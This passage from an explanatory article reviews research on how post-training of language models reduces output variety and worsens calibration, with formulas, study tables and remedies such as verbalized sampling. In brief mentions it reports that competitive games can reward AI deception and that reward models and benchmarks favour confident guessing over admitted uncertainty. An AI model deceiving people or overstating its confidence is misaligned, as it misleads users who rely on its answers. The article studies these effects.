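*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, whose effect the KL penalty only limits. The two accounts are compatible, since both imply that a weak penalty leaves little variety.

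The ratings themselves may also favour conventional replies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and model it by adding a term to the reward:

r = true quality + α × log p₀

Here p₀ is the reply's probability under the starting model, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

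p ∝ p₀^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so a joke that was three times as likely as an equally good one becomes nine times as likely. This sharpening could turn a slight bias towards 7 into a strong one.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. Raters found the more typical reply more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. These estimates use probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula for whole replies. Equally correct replies can also differ in clarity, so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clearer writing.

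### Variety after each training stage

An early test of the training stages only partly supports the theory. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

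Raising the KL penalty reduced variety further, although according to the formula it should have kept the model closer to its more varied fine-tuned version. But the RLHF model wrote better summaries than the fine-tuned version, including of news articles, which it had not trained on.

In newer models, fine-tuning can reduce the variety of answers more than preference training does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of Olmo 3 7B's training. It compared the Think version, which reasons before answering, with the Instruct version, which answers directly. The table shows changes in variety, averaged over 15 tasks, in percentage points, with the base model set at 100%.

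| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

Think learned from the answers of only two other models, which probably explains its large early loss of variety. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned version and trained on answers from more sources, which restored some variety before DPO removed it again. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model preserved 93% of its variety, but the resulting models were far less accurate.

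Fine-tuning can make a model's output more varied as well as less. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out too varied for the target data and others not varied enough, and that fine-tuning can correct both errors.

### When predictability helps

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers only, 57 to 64% of the loss remained in mathematics, so the rest came from the removal of wrong answers. On one coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained.

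Users who want one right answer are usually better off with the predictable model. On school mathematics problems, Think's answers were correct 93% of the time and the base model's 56%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but Think was still more accurate.

Stories are a harder case because the tuned models' stories were 63% less varied than the base model's, yet GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred them more than 97% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini is also a tuned model and may share their bias toward conventional writing. Human readers' preferences in West and Potts's poetry contest were less one-sided. West and Potts also point out that predictability in competitive games may be good for safety, because such games can reward deception.

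### Asking for several answers

Users can recover some variety through prompting. In *verbalized sampling*, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several replies, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. A model that always tells the same joke when asked for one can still produce a varied list, because the most typical response to a request for several jokes is a range of different ones.

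On creative writing, verbalized sampling raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of an ordinary prompt. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, the variety score for poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score after DPO was about 30%, or two-thirds of the base model's level.

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several replies and their probabilities, but the probabilities may add less variety than the request for several replies. People rated how different the two outputs in a pair were, on a scale from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 when the prompt asked for five jokes, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did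 about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't solve the problem alone. But the change they tested was switching off Think's reasoning, which lowered accuracy without restoring variety. They did not try asking for several answers at once. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists methods developers can use during training, such as keeping rare but good replies in the preference data or rewarding novelty directly.

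### Confidence and accuracy

If training concentrates probability on one answer, the model can also look more certain than it should. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps:

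ECE = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 55% confidence and gets 50% of them right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, where 0 is perfect calibration.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it less so.

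The formula for the optimum suggests how this can happen. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A is correct 60% of the time. If the reward model scores A 0.3 points higher than B and β is 0.1, the tuned model gives A a probability of about 97%. It still picks A and is right just as often, but its confidence has risen by about 37 percentage points.

More recent open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measured ECE from the probabilities the models gave to all four options, and tested the tuned models with and without their chat format.

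| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned (plain text) | ECE, tuned (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

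Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model but less well calibrated. Most of the loss of calibration appeared even in plain text, so the chat format caused only a small part of it. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage did not help. When they did so, the average expected calibration error was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models in chat format.

Tuned models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own. When the same answer appeared in the user's message, average confidence fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers measured it, and calibration improved. A simple remedy is for users to paste a model's answer into a new message and ask how likely it is to be right. However, the test may exaggerate the benefit because it asked about all four options, three of which are always wrong, so lowering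 confidence in every option would have improved the score.

These comparisons cover all of post-training, and the evidence is mixed on which stage is responsible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite one study that attributes the effect to instruction tuning and synthetic data, and another in which reward models scored confident replies higher whether or not they were correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on the same data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence, but reinforcement learning and DPO did not.

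Standard tests also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. A developer who trains for high scores on such tests will reward confident guessing even without using human preferences in training.

Developers can train models directly for calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to state a narrow range of confidence levels, which gives reinforcement learning little variation to learn from. The paper proposes first fine-tuning a model on confidence levels derived from its own sampled attempts. Reinforcement learning that takes confidence into account then improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.
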